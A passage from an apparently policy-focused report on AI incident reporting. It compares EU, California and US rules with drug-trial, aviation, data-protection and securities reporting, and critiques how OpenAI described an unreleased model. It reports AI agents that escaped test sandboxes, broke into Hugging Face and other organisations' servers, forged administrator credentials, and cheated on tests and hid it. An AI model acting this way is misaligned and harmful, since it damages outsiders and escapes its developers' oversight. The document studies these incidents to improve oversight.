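| EU Code, serious harm | 4 August | The same objections as for a cybersecurity breach, and the harm may not have been serious |
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | The same objections as under the Code |

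The European deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach fell eight days before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to issue fines. A company that missed the deadline would still have broken its commitment under the Code, but it is uncertain whether the Commission could punish a failure that was complete by the time its power began.

Anthropic had identified its three incidents by 24 July, so a European report on a cybersecurity breach would have been due by 29 July at the latest, a day before Anthropic told the public on 30 July. A company that plans to publish within days may therefore still have to report to the authorities before it makes its public statement.

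OpenAI named its models publicly on 21 July, so by then it had enough information for a first report to any of these authorities. When it is unclear whether a duty applies, it is sensible to file a short report, mark it as precautionary and correct it later. California lets developers amend their reports and keeps them out of public records, and in Europe filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The main drawback is that a regulator may ask questions, but a company that has announced a break-in will face them anyway.

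### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the authorities

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). Herbosch argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. By 23 July, President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure.

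According to The Next Web, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the Commission received OpenAI's report on the German wiki. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew of the episode weeks before the public did. Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what a company will do next. The wiki case does not fit well into any of the categories for which the Code sets deadlines, so OpenAI's decision to report it suggests that a company can treat those categories as a minimum.

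In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Brussels has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a required report on the incident. If the Commission does regard that report as required, it already believes that the duty to report can cover an escape during testing.

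Less is known about Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents before it sent them formal questions, but those documents were not necessarily incident reports under Article 55. Neither company is known to have reported to California. Because California keeps these reports confidential, the public can't tell whether each company filed one or decided that SB 53 did not apply.

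Reporting depends on the developer noticing the incident, so a deadline of five or 15 days does not prevent a long delay in detection, such as Anthropic's.

### The Commission's questions

On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the AI Office had begun to enforce the rules and had sent requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She named no companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient. Among other things, the Office wanted to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

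It is not entirely clear how much these questions concerned the break-ins. Soares had already described a first round of formal requests in September, on much the same subjects. Virkkunen said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the breaches.

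The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January, according to a 4 December Bloomberg report that Stanciuc describes. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg.

### Whether the research exemption covers these tests

The main legal objection to an investigation is that Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI never intended to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around ideas such as placing something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

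There are good reasons for the exemption. Developers have to be able to try dangerous things with a model to find out whether it is safe to sell. If every failed experiment exposed them to a fine of 3% of turnover, they might run fewer of the tests that reveal problems.

The Commission reads the Act differently. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its first large training run. Those risks expressly include loss of control and cyber offence, as Fortune (2026) reported when enforcement began. On this view, a company has to manage the danger of a test while the test is running. This fits Stanciuc's account of the planned investigations, in which people familiar with them said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, a different charge from failing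 to report.

The text of the Act gives the Commission some support. The preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and it limits the exemption for internal use to processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. However, the same passage excludes models used only for research before their release, so both sides can cite it. Article 2(8) offers weaker support. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as something a company sets out to do. Although the agents ended up on other people's servers, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic meant to test its models there. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) concludes that companies can't assume a model is outside the law just because they keep it in-house.

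The Commission's best argument may be about the models that were already on sale. Customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol when it took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI can hardly claim that it was testing the model before release. OpenAI could answer that it tested a version with reduced safeguards, which was not on the market. But that reasoning would let any company avoid the law by turning off a product's safeguards, even though the product is most dangerous without them.

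An incident that involves only an internal model would be much harder for the Commission. Companies may keep more of their strongest models internal, so this case is likely to come up. If the exemption covers such models, a company could avoid European reporting by never selling the model, even if it broke into a European company's servers. The EU would do better to amend the Act than to wait for a court to decide. The exemption could still cover tests that stay inside the developer's own systems, but end once a model reaches somebody else's.

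The AI Office's strongest powers are to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, which would be of little use against a model that was never released. OpenAI had also stopped using IM1 by the time these powers took effect. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut one model down and is using another. He thinks preventing the next incident is more important, and suggests that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office already has enough legal power, including access to models, but needs more experts and political backing.

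### Proposals to change American law

No US federal law requires AI developers to report incidents like these. Several proposals followed the July break-in, but most would give the government other powers without changing reporting requirements.

Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress. Six members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to security audits by independent auditors, whom the Department of Commerce would accredit. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had escaped its control. Senator Mark Warner proposed that the National Security Agency test powerful models before companies release them to the public.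 As Reuters describes it, Warner's plan would not have covered IM1, which OpenAI never meant to release.

For a kill switch to work, developers must notice what their models are doing and be required to report it. Homeland Security could not have ordered a shutdown in time in July, because even OpenAI did not connect the attack with its tests until a week after the attack had ended.

The Senate has been less specific. In his inquiry, Hawley put questions to OpenAI but did not accompany them with a bill on reporting. In September, senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Public descriptions of the bill did not mention incident reports. OpenAI was meanwhile lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

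States have moved faster, mainly on audits. In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California enacted SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. LaCasse describes SB 813's assessments as covering models released on the market, so they may also miss models used only internally.

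Two proposals would require more disclosure to the public. Johnston wants lawmakers to expand the existing state laws so that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company causes it. Delangue wants the law to make companies publish their agents' records, showing what the engineers asked for and what the agents did.

Each of these ideas has reasonable objections. An audit examines a company at one moment, but OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July and had agents on the internet within about a day. An auditor who had approved the sandbox in June would have given false reassurance. Auditors also need deep access to models that thieves would like to steal. Full agent records could expose victims' private data and teach attackers how the break-in worked, so Delangue's proposal would need redactions, which someone outside the company would have to check.

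A wider duty to report could also overwhelm the regulator. If California removed the catastrophic-risk condition from its deception clause, developers might have to report every model that hid its cheating on a test, and models often do this. A better change would be to add a new category for any model that gets past the access controls of a system outside the company, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would have covered the Hugging Face incident and all of Anthropic's break-ins, but not the routine cheating. It would also have left out the German wiki incident, where the agents broke a rule but did not get past any access control.

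Opponents of state laws object more broadly that companies will have to follow a different rule in every state. The White House has sided with them. IAPP reports that an executive order is meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. California and New York already start counting their reporting deadlines at different moments, and one good federal rule would be simpler for everyone.

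A weak federal rule could leave the public worse off than the current mix of rules. SB 53 lets California accept reports made under a federal standard only if that standard is at least as strict as its own, but this condition would no longer apply if Congress preempted SB 53. Anyone assessing a federal bill should therefore check whether it overrides state law, and whether it would at least replace the 15-day reports and the quarterly summaries on internal models that California now receives.

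## How other fields report incidents

The AI laws of 2026 do not make clear whether a developer must report a break-in by a model it never released. Other industries have dealt with similar problems for much longer. Drug companies must report harm from medicines not yet on sale, and airlines must report some events in which nobody was hurt.

The rules differ most in who has to report. In drug trials and aviation, whoever runs the dangerous product must report. In cybersecurity and data protection, the duty falls mostly on the organisation that was breached or had its data taken. In the July 2026 incident, that organisation was Hugging Face, but OpenAI had most of the facts.

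### Drug trials

A company testing a new drug on people (the "sponsor") must watch for harm long before the drug goes on sale. The section on *IND safety reporting* in the US Code of Federal Regulations (IND means "investigational new drug") requires the sponsor to report a suspected reaction if it is both serious and unexpected and there is evidence that the drug caused it.

"Serious" reactions include those that cause death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or birth defects. A reaction is "unexpected" if it is not in the investigator brochure, which lists known risks for trial doctors, or if it is more severe or more specific than the brochure describes. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes.

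Once the sponsor determines that the information qualifies, it has 15 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and every investigator (a doctor running a trial with the drug). If an unexpected reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must tell the FDA within seven calendar days of first receiving the information, so time spent deliberating counts toward the deadline. The FDA's summary, *IND Application Reporting*, also counts the 15 days from first receipt. This is stricter than the regulation, and a careful sponsor would work to the earlier date.

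Investigators also send these reports to the ethics board that oversees their trial. WCG's *FDA IND Safety Reporting Guidance* calls for them within five calendar days. Participants usually hear from their trial doctors, often through a revised consent form.

The public does not normally see the individual reports. The FDA will not confirm that a trial application exists unless someone has already disclosed it. But a separate law requires sponsors to register most trials beyond the earliest phase on a public website, and later to post results that include serious adverse events. People can therefore find out that an unreleased drug is being tested, but the details stay with the regulator.

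The sponsor must also report findings from animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people. The closest equivalent for AI is misbehaviour that stays inside the developer's own systems. OpenAI's staff noticed the internet access around 26 May. If a similar rule had applied and they had recognised the risk that day, their report would have been due by 10 June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. With each new report, the sponsor must also identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse them together. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to compare the scanning on 27 June with the internet access in May.

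Drug rules separate the results of a trial from its accidents. If a trial measures how many patients die, the sponsor reports those deaths as the trial plan describes. But it must still promptly report a death from a severe allergic reaction that the drug seems to have caused. Similarly, in ExploitGym, a successful attack inside the sandbox was a result, and the attack on Hugging Face was an accident. Sponsors must also file trial reports for new trials of drugs already on sale, so OpenAI could not have escaped a similar rule by arguing that its test version of Sol was not the product.

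The comparison with drug trials is harder to make when a model breaks into a stranger's computer. A trial participant has agreed to take the drug, has heard about the risks and has a doctor watching for side effects. Staff who use an internal model are in a roughly similar position. The computer's owner is more like a passer-by who catches an infection from someone in a vaccine trial. The passer-by didn't agree to take part and might never connect the illness with the trial.

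Drug reporting relies on doctors to notice harm, but nobody was doing that for the organisations that Anthropic's models entered. AI incident rules modelled on drug reporting would therefore also need to make the developer search for effects on outsiders and tell them directly.

The word "unexpected" would also be hard to apply to an internal-only model, which may have no system card and so no list of known risks to compare an incident with. If the developer did write a system card and listed sandbox escapes in it, the developer could call every later escape expected. The drug rules limit this loophole by requiring a report when there is a clinically important increase in the rate of a known serious reaction.

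### Aviation accidents

American aviation has the shortest deadline. *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately, by the fastest means available, of any accident that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft.

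It also applies to a list of incidents that may have hurt nobody, such as an in-flight fire, a flight control failure, an airliner landing on a taxiway, and some near collisions. A crew can recognise most of these without judging how close they came to disaster. An AI regulator could write a similar list, which might include a model reaching the internet from a sealed sandbox or an agent using a password that nobody gave it. OpenAI's on-call staff could have matched the events of 27 June to such a list even though they misjudged the danger.

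Damage to other people's property must be reported if repairs would cost more than $25,000. California's property damage threshold for a "catastrophic risk" is $1 billion, 40,000 times as high.

An aircraft's operator gives the NTSB whatever facts it has in the first call. It must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but for a lesser incident it files one only if the NTSB asks. The operator must also preserve the wreckage and all recordings and maintenance records until the NTSB takes them over or releases them. These rules apply whether or not the aircraft is on sale, so they cover a prototype on a test flight.

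According to Aviatize's *NTSB Part 830 (Accident & Incident Reporting)*, the NTSB is an independent agency, separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. The NTSB publishes its investigation findings, so the public learns much more about a plane crash than about a reaction in a drug trial.

Immediate notice works in aviation because crews and airlines usually know at once that something has gone wrong. Anthropic took until August to discover its January break-in, and it could do so only because it had kept the transcript. A duty to preserve records that begins only when an incident is discovered would come too late in such a case. AI developers need to keep the logs of ordinary tests for many months, even when they have no reason to suspect a problem.

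### Confidential reports of near misses

Aviation has another system for reporting mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send it accounts of errors and close calls, and NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will waive the fine or licence suspension for a person who reported the violation to NASA within ten days, though it can still put the violation on record. The waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found that person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.

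This protection increases reporting because it makes reporting a mistake safer than keeping quiet. A pilot who drifts off the assigned altitude and then corrects it may be the only one who knows, and it would be sensible to say nothing if they could lose their licence by reporting it. The protection gives the pilot a reason to report, since having filed a report helps them if the FAA finds out. Pilots may also trust NASA more than an agency that can suspend them.

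Similar protection could help the engineers who run AI tests. It would have given the responders who let ExploitGym continue on 27 June a reason to describe their decision candidly to someone outside the company. Aviation's limits on this protection would suit AI too. A developer could earn protection for the scanning in June but not for the break-in at Hugging Face, and it should lose protection if it reports a fault and then restarts the same test without fixing the cause.

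A waiver may be worth less to the companies themselves. AI developers hold no licence that a regulator could suspend, and they probably fear headlines and Senate inquiries more than fines. Confidentiality would attract them more, but it is hard to provide in such a small industry. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers. If a report described a model that had just disproved a famous conjecture, anyone who follows the field could identify its maker, even with the name removed.

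### Personal data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to report security breaches that expose, alter or destroy that data. The controller must tell its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can send missing details later. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them without undue delay. A company that only stores data for a controller must alert that controller without undue delay.

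In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to extend the deadline to 96 hours and to require reports only for high-risk breaches. The proposal may since have become law, so the current rule is worth checking.

If the agents took personal data that the regulation protects, Hugging Face could have been responsible for reporting the breach. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, so its 72-hour deadline for reporting would have been 19 July at the latest. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not connect their investigations until 20 July, so Hugging Face would have had to report before it knew who held the copies. Both the authority and the people whose data was taken would want to know that.

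It is less clear whether OpenAI is a controller. It never decided to collect Hugging Face's data, which suggests it is not. But once its agents had copied the data, OpenAI had to decide whether to keep, examine or delete it, and those are a controller's decisions. A company in this position should tell the original controller at once, so that the controller can meet its own reporting deadline whether or not the company is one too.

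The regulation has no general exemption for products still in testing, so IM1's unreleased status would not have mattered. But the regulation protects only personal data, and four private code repositories and a wiki for programmers might contain almost none.

### Critical infrastructure in the United States

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022, but its reporting duties have not started. Under the U.S. Code, they begin only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, though others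 may do so voluntarily.

Once the US Department of Homeland Security's cyber incident reporting rule takes effect, covered organisations will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment and 72 hours to report a substantial incident, counted from when they reasonably believe the incident occurred. The government has not published the final text, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), so the April 2024 proposal is still the best guide to what counts as substantial.

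Under that proposal, which CISA (2024) summarised, an incident is substantial if it causes, for example, a substantial loss of confidentiality or a disruption of business. Deliberate theft of sensitive data would probably qualify, but failed attempts to gain access would not, nor would an incident that put an organisation at imminent risk without causing one of the listed effects. The proposed rule would therefore not cover near misses, which matter so much in aviation.

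The break-in at Hugging Face would probably be serious enough to report, but it isn't clear whether Hugging Face would count as critical infrastructure. The law applies to an organisation that "experiences" an incident. OpenAI experienced one when agents took administrator control of its research cluster, so if the law covered OpenAI, the company might have to report the damage to its own servers but not the damage to Hugging Face's.

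CIRCIA handles testing well because it excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. A company can hire people to attack its network without having to report each successful attack. Hugging Face made no such request, so the exclusion would not apply, whatever OpenAI's purpose in running the test. The EU's research exemption, by contrast, depends on whether a product has reached the market, regardless of whether the victim agreed to the attack.

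The law also includes protections for organisations that report incidents. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* exempts the reports from public records laws and bars their use as evidence in court. Regulators generally can't take action against an organisation based on information they obtained only from its report. Much of this protection also applies to voluntary reports. CISA warns others without naming the victim.

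This protection suits Hugging Face much better than OpenAI, because the government may still use a report to investigate and prosecute a crime arising from the incident. A victim has little to fear from that, but a developer whose model carried out the intrusion might be the suspect. The protection also covers only the report and documents written solely to prepare it, so a court could still demand the agents' logs.

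### Companies with listed shares

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to publicly disclose important cyber incidents. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, a company has four business days after determining that an incident is material to publish its nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. "Material" roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

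The four days start when the company makes its decision. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the disclosure form, points out that this can be days or weeks after the company discovers the incident, although it must decide "without unreasonable delay". The SEC can also allow a delay if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

Anthropic had identified its first three break-ins by Friday 24 July. If it had been a listed company then and had judged them material that day, the deadline for its filing would have been Thursday 30 July, the day it actually told the public.

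But OpenAI might never have had to file. The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers danger to a company's own information systems and the information on them. Those systems include ones the company uses but doesn't own, such as a cloud service, but it would be odd to count someone else's hacked server as one of them. OpenAI's loss of control over its research cluster fits the definition, but the damage to Hugging Face fits it poorly.

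The rule protects investors, so an incident must also be material to them. A few hundred rows of somebody else's data would hardly affect the value of a large AI company. The consequences of the break-in might affect it, for example if a regulator restricts a product or the company has to stop a major training run. The company might then have to inform investors under other disclosure rules, even if the break-in did not meet this definition.

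Anthropic became subject to these rules when it listed its shares in November 2026. It now has to disclose material cyber incidents within the four days and describe in its annual reports how it manages cyber risk. Weil's *SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Requirements Begin* lists the annual-report requirement as the second half of the same SEC rule. The listing does not require Anthropic to announce every break-in by one of its models, and Anthropic had already published the four known cases.

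However, Anthropic's wording now carries more legal risk. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something material, and the SEC can take action. An early account that later needs correcting, like Anthropic's July post, could now lead to such a claim. Lawyers may respond by cutting a statement down to very little. A better response is to label early findings as provisional and correct them promptly, which gives investors and victims the same accurate picture.

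Companies can also publish more than the rule requires. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had reported new cyber incidents since April 2024. Twenty-six of them used the part of the form meant for other events, where companies increasingly report incidents that are not material. The firm thinks SEC guidance may have encouraged this practice. Anthropic could use the same part of the form for a break-in that harmed only outsiders.

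### What an AI incident record would need

Even a report filed quickly under one of these systems might not explain why a model misbehaved. According to Mascellino, CISA's revised form includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. Defenders could use the answers, but would not learn from them what instructions an AI agent had or whether its monitors were on.

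*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries to incidents involving AI agents. It sorts causes into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as OpenAI training IM1 while the message board was open. Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as the weak sandbox. "Cognitive errors" are faults in how an agent takes in information, interprets it, chooses an action or carries it out. Claude's decision to continue after recognising a real company would be one. The term describes visible behaviour and does not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

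Investigators need more than a narrative of the incident to find these causes. Ezell and colleagues say that developers should include some information in the incident report, and keep other information to provide on request.

| Type of information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Extracts, without private data | Every prompt, output and action, the model's written reasoning, and the times |
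| The AI system | The exact version, run settings that are not sensitive, and links to published documents | Training methods, a history of changes, and secure access to the same version |
| Tools | What each tool was and what it let the agent do or reach | How the agent gained access, what it tried and what errors occurred |

Public databases of AI incidents contain almost none of this information, because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions. Developers have it, but outsiders can't check the developers' analysis.

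Investigators may need access to the same version of a model to rerun an incident, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They can't do this if the developer has deleted the model, so a developer that withdraws a model after an incident should keep its files in secure storage, as OpenAI did with IM1.

If an unreleased model has no published documents to link to, the developer would have to attach a description of it to the record. The record should also state which safeguards and monitors were off, which other teams were running the model, and what the agents wrote to one another. These exchanges are needed because, in July, no single agent's log would have shown how thousands of messages spread the idea of looking for answers at Hugging Face.

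Full logs can contain private data and working attack methods, and Ezell and colleagues found no secure system for sharing them between organisations. Regulators may also lack the expertise to interpret the logs. A model's written reasoning does not always match what produces its actions, so investigators should compare it with the record of what the model did.

### The rules side by side

A developer writing its own policy could adopt the rule from drug trials and aviation that whoever runs the product must report incidents. The best exemption to add comes from CIRCIA, the US law on reporting cyber incidents, which exempts only tests that the system's owner requested. The table sets out the other rules.

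| Field | What triggers a report | Deadline and recipient | What the public learns | Products not yet on sale | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug trials | A serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused; worrying laboratory findings | 15 days to the FDA and all investigators; 7 days to the FDA if fatal or life-threatening | That most trials exist, and later their results | Included | Participants consent and have doctors watching them; the owner of a hacked computer has neither protection |
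| US aviation accidents | Death, serious injury, substantial damage or a listed incident | Immediately to the NTSB; in writing within 10 days of an accident | The investigators' findings | Included | A crash is obvious, but a break-in can stay hidden for months |
| US aviation near misses | A person's choice to report | 10 days to NASA, to qualify for the waiver | Reports without names | Included | There are too few leading AI developers for anonymity to work well |
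| EU personal data | A breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours to the data protection authority; without undue delay to people at high risk | Usually nothing, unless they are affected | Included | The organisation that held the data reports, and it may not know whose model took it |
| US critical infrastructure (not yet in force) | A substantial incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours to CISA | Warnings that do not name the victim | Included | The victim reports, and the legal protection is weakest for a developer that may be a suspect |
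| US listed companies | A material incident affecting the company's own systems | Four business days after the company decides that it is material, in a public filing | The filing | Included | A break-in can badly harm a stranger without mattering to investors |

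## Describing a model that nobody outside can inspect

When a developer reports a break-in by an unreleased model, readers cannot try the model themselves. Even the outside investigators OpenAI invited had no access to IM1. Readers therefore depend on the developer's description, and OpenAI reworded its description of IM1 twice in five weeks.

### What to include

A public statement should give seven facts about the model. The developer can keep some of the detail behind each one private.

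1. A stable name. Readers need one to tell whether two announcements concern the same model. Any label will do if the developer uses it every time, so the internal codename can stay secret.
2. How the model relates to released and planned ones. Customers will want to know whether they already use a close relative of it, or soon will. The developer does not have to name the coming product or give its launch date.
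3. How capable it is, compared with a model that people can test. The clearest comparison is both models' scores on the same public test, run with the same amount of computing. The exact size of the model can stay private.
4. What the developer built it for. A model trained to work for days without giving up is likely to cause different trouble from one trained to hold conversations. One sentence on the aim is enough, without the training methods.
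5. Which safeguards were on and which were off, including refusals, filters, the system prompt and monitoring. The developer can list the types without explaining how each one works.
6. Who could use it, and roughly how many copies were running. Readers can judge from this how widely the risk extended, and they don't need the names of staff.
7. What has happened to it since. Somebody may still be running the model, an older saved version of it or another model made from it. The location of the files should stay secret.

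Leaving out a detail is acceptable if readers simply know less as a result, but not if it leads them to believe something false. If OpenAI had never mentioned IM1's size, for example, readers just wouldn't have known it, but calling IM1 a "pre-release" model made them think they knew something about the company's next product.

A developer should have most of these facts on the first day. OpenAI needed a long investigation to work out which model had entered which server, but it would have known from the start whether it planned to sell IM1.

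### OpenAI's three descriptions

The table shows what OpenAI had told the public about IM1 by each date.

| Fact | 21 July | 28 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | None | Internal Model 1 |
| Relation to other models | "Pre-release" | Never meant for release | Never meant for release; a separate model from the Astra family also misbehaved |
| Ability | "Even more capable" than Sol | Nothing new | "Highly capable"; comparable in scale to Sol |
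| Purpose | Not stated | Research | Research, with training for persistence and for work with other agents |
| Safeguards | Reduced cyber refusals; no production classifiers | Nothing new | Also no production system prompt or automatic review of risky actions |
| Users | Not stated | Closed to researchers | A small number of staff |
| Status | Not stated | Deactivated and encrypted | Files locked away; models derived from it stopped too |

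The most misleading word on 21 July was "pre-release", which most people would take to mean that the model was on its way to customers. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that most people believed the disclosure involved GPT-6, the name under which Astra later appeared. A business planning to buy OpenAI's next model would have thought it was about to be offered the one that broke into Hugging Face. Willison more carefully called the model "a new, as-yet undisclosed model".

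The missing name also led to a mix-up between two models. A day earlier, OpenAI had published its account of a long-running model that escaped a sandbox to post on GitHub. In *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrongly identified that model as the unnamed one in the ExploitGym test. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's statement about the test mentioned the earlier post and said the safeguards described there were off during the test.

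Kahn and Forlini may have been right that the two models were the same. Both were unreleased and persistent, and OpenAI's later description of IM1 does not settle the question. If they were the same model, OpenAI had already caught it escaping once, and then ran it on a hacking test without the safeguards OpenAI had built in response. If they were different, at least two internal models had escaped. Either finding would be serious, and naming the model in each post would have shown readers which was true.

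The 28 July update corrected the mistake about OpenAI's release plans but left other false impressions. The term "research prototype" suggests a small or half-finished model, but IM1 turned out to be about as large as OpenAI's best public model.

A reader on 28 July would also have believed that OpenAI had switched everything off, when a closely related model was still running. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that staff had reported all work with IM1's family of models shut down by 23 July. It then found another checkpoint (a version saved during training) and shut that down on 29 July. The checkpoint was seeing little use, and OpenAI had strictly said only that the prototype itself was off in its update.

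By 26 August, OpenAI had covered most of the list. The phrase most open to misreading was now "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", which readers could take to mean "about as capable as Sol". Scale usually refers to a model's size or the computing used to train it, and OpenAI did not specify which. Models of the same size can differ greatly in ability if their developer trained them differently. In August, OpenAI called IM1 "highly capable" without repeating or withdrawing its July phrase, "even more capable". Someone who read only the July statement would have ranked IM1 above Sol, but the August statement alone might have led them to rank the two models level.

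OpenAI could have prevented this by publishing each model's score on the same test. ExploitGym would be a poor choice because the agents spent much of July trying to cheat on it, but there are many other tests. Scores would also have given readers a more precise comparison than "even more capable", which had already made some of them suspect advertising.

The comparison of scale was still the most useful thing defenders learned about the model. In August, they learned that a model of about Sol's size could lead an attack like this after training for persistence and teamwork. In July, they could have supposed that it required a bigger model than any on sale. Other developers have models of that size, or soon will. OpenAI warned that many other companies' models, including openly downloadable ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

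The July agents were so effective partly because of their models' size and training, but also because OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. The agents that reasoned longest did most of the damage. The number of agents also contributed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the ExploitGym experiments that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. Customers who judged IM1 by their own experience of Sol would therefore have underestimated it. Knowing that only "a small number" of staff used IM1 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because one researcher can start thousands of agents.

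Even in August, the model had no consistent name. OpenAI called it "Internal Model 1" in its blog post and "the internal-only research model" in the technical report it published the same day. METR also published that day and called it the "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM, noting that this was OpenAI's term. Readers of all three documents had to work out that they described the same model.

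OpenAI could have avoided most of this with a paragraph on 21 July. The following one uses only facts that it later published:

> We will call this model Internal Model 1. It is a research model that a few of our staff used, and we do not plan to release it. It is similar in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, and we trained it to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. During the test it ran without our production classifiers, system prompt or automatic review of risky actions, and our reasoning monitors were not running. We are shutting it down, along with any models derived from it, and will confirm when we have finished.

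A rival would learn little from this paragraph about how to build such a model. OpenAI could have added the test scores once it had them.

### The model from the Astra family

In its 28 July update, OpenAI also said that no models planned for upcoming release "were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". That claim can be tested against a second internal-only model, the relative of Astra that took administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure on 19 July.

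Agents running on this second model were taking a separate test. According to OpenAI, they found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, including a stored signing key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging credentials. They used these to create a new administrator credential for themselves, which Artifactory accepted.

OpenAI's claim passes the test. Sol was already on sale, OpenAI never meant to release IM1, and the Astra-family model acted six days after the Hugging Face compromise ended. OpenAI also said that the agents' attacks on its own systems did not contribute to that compromise.

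But the claim is true only because OpenAI worded it narrowly. It covers models "planned for upcoming release", which leaves out closely related models, and "exploiting Hugging Face", which leaves out the attack on OpenAI itself. A model closely related to the next product had picked up tools left over from the same run of misbehaviour and used them to take administrator access, yet most readers would have concluded that the product had no connection with the incident.

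It is hard to judge how much this should worry Astra's customers. Astra had different post-training and might have ignored the key. OpenAI has not explained what else the two models share, and outsiders can't compare them. It would help to know whether OpenAI put Astra in the same situation and, if so, what Astra did.

The relationship was also easy to miss. OpenAI disclosed it in the part of the technical report about its own infrastructure. Its blog post of the same day described the takeover of the research cluster and discussed Astra's abilities, but did not connect the two. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the relationship.

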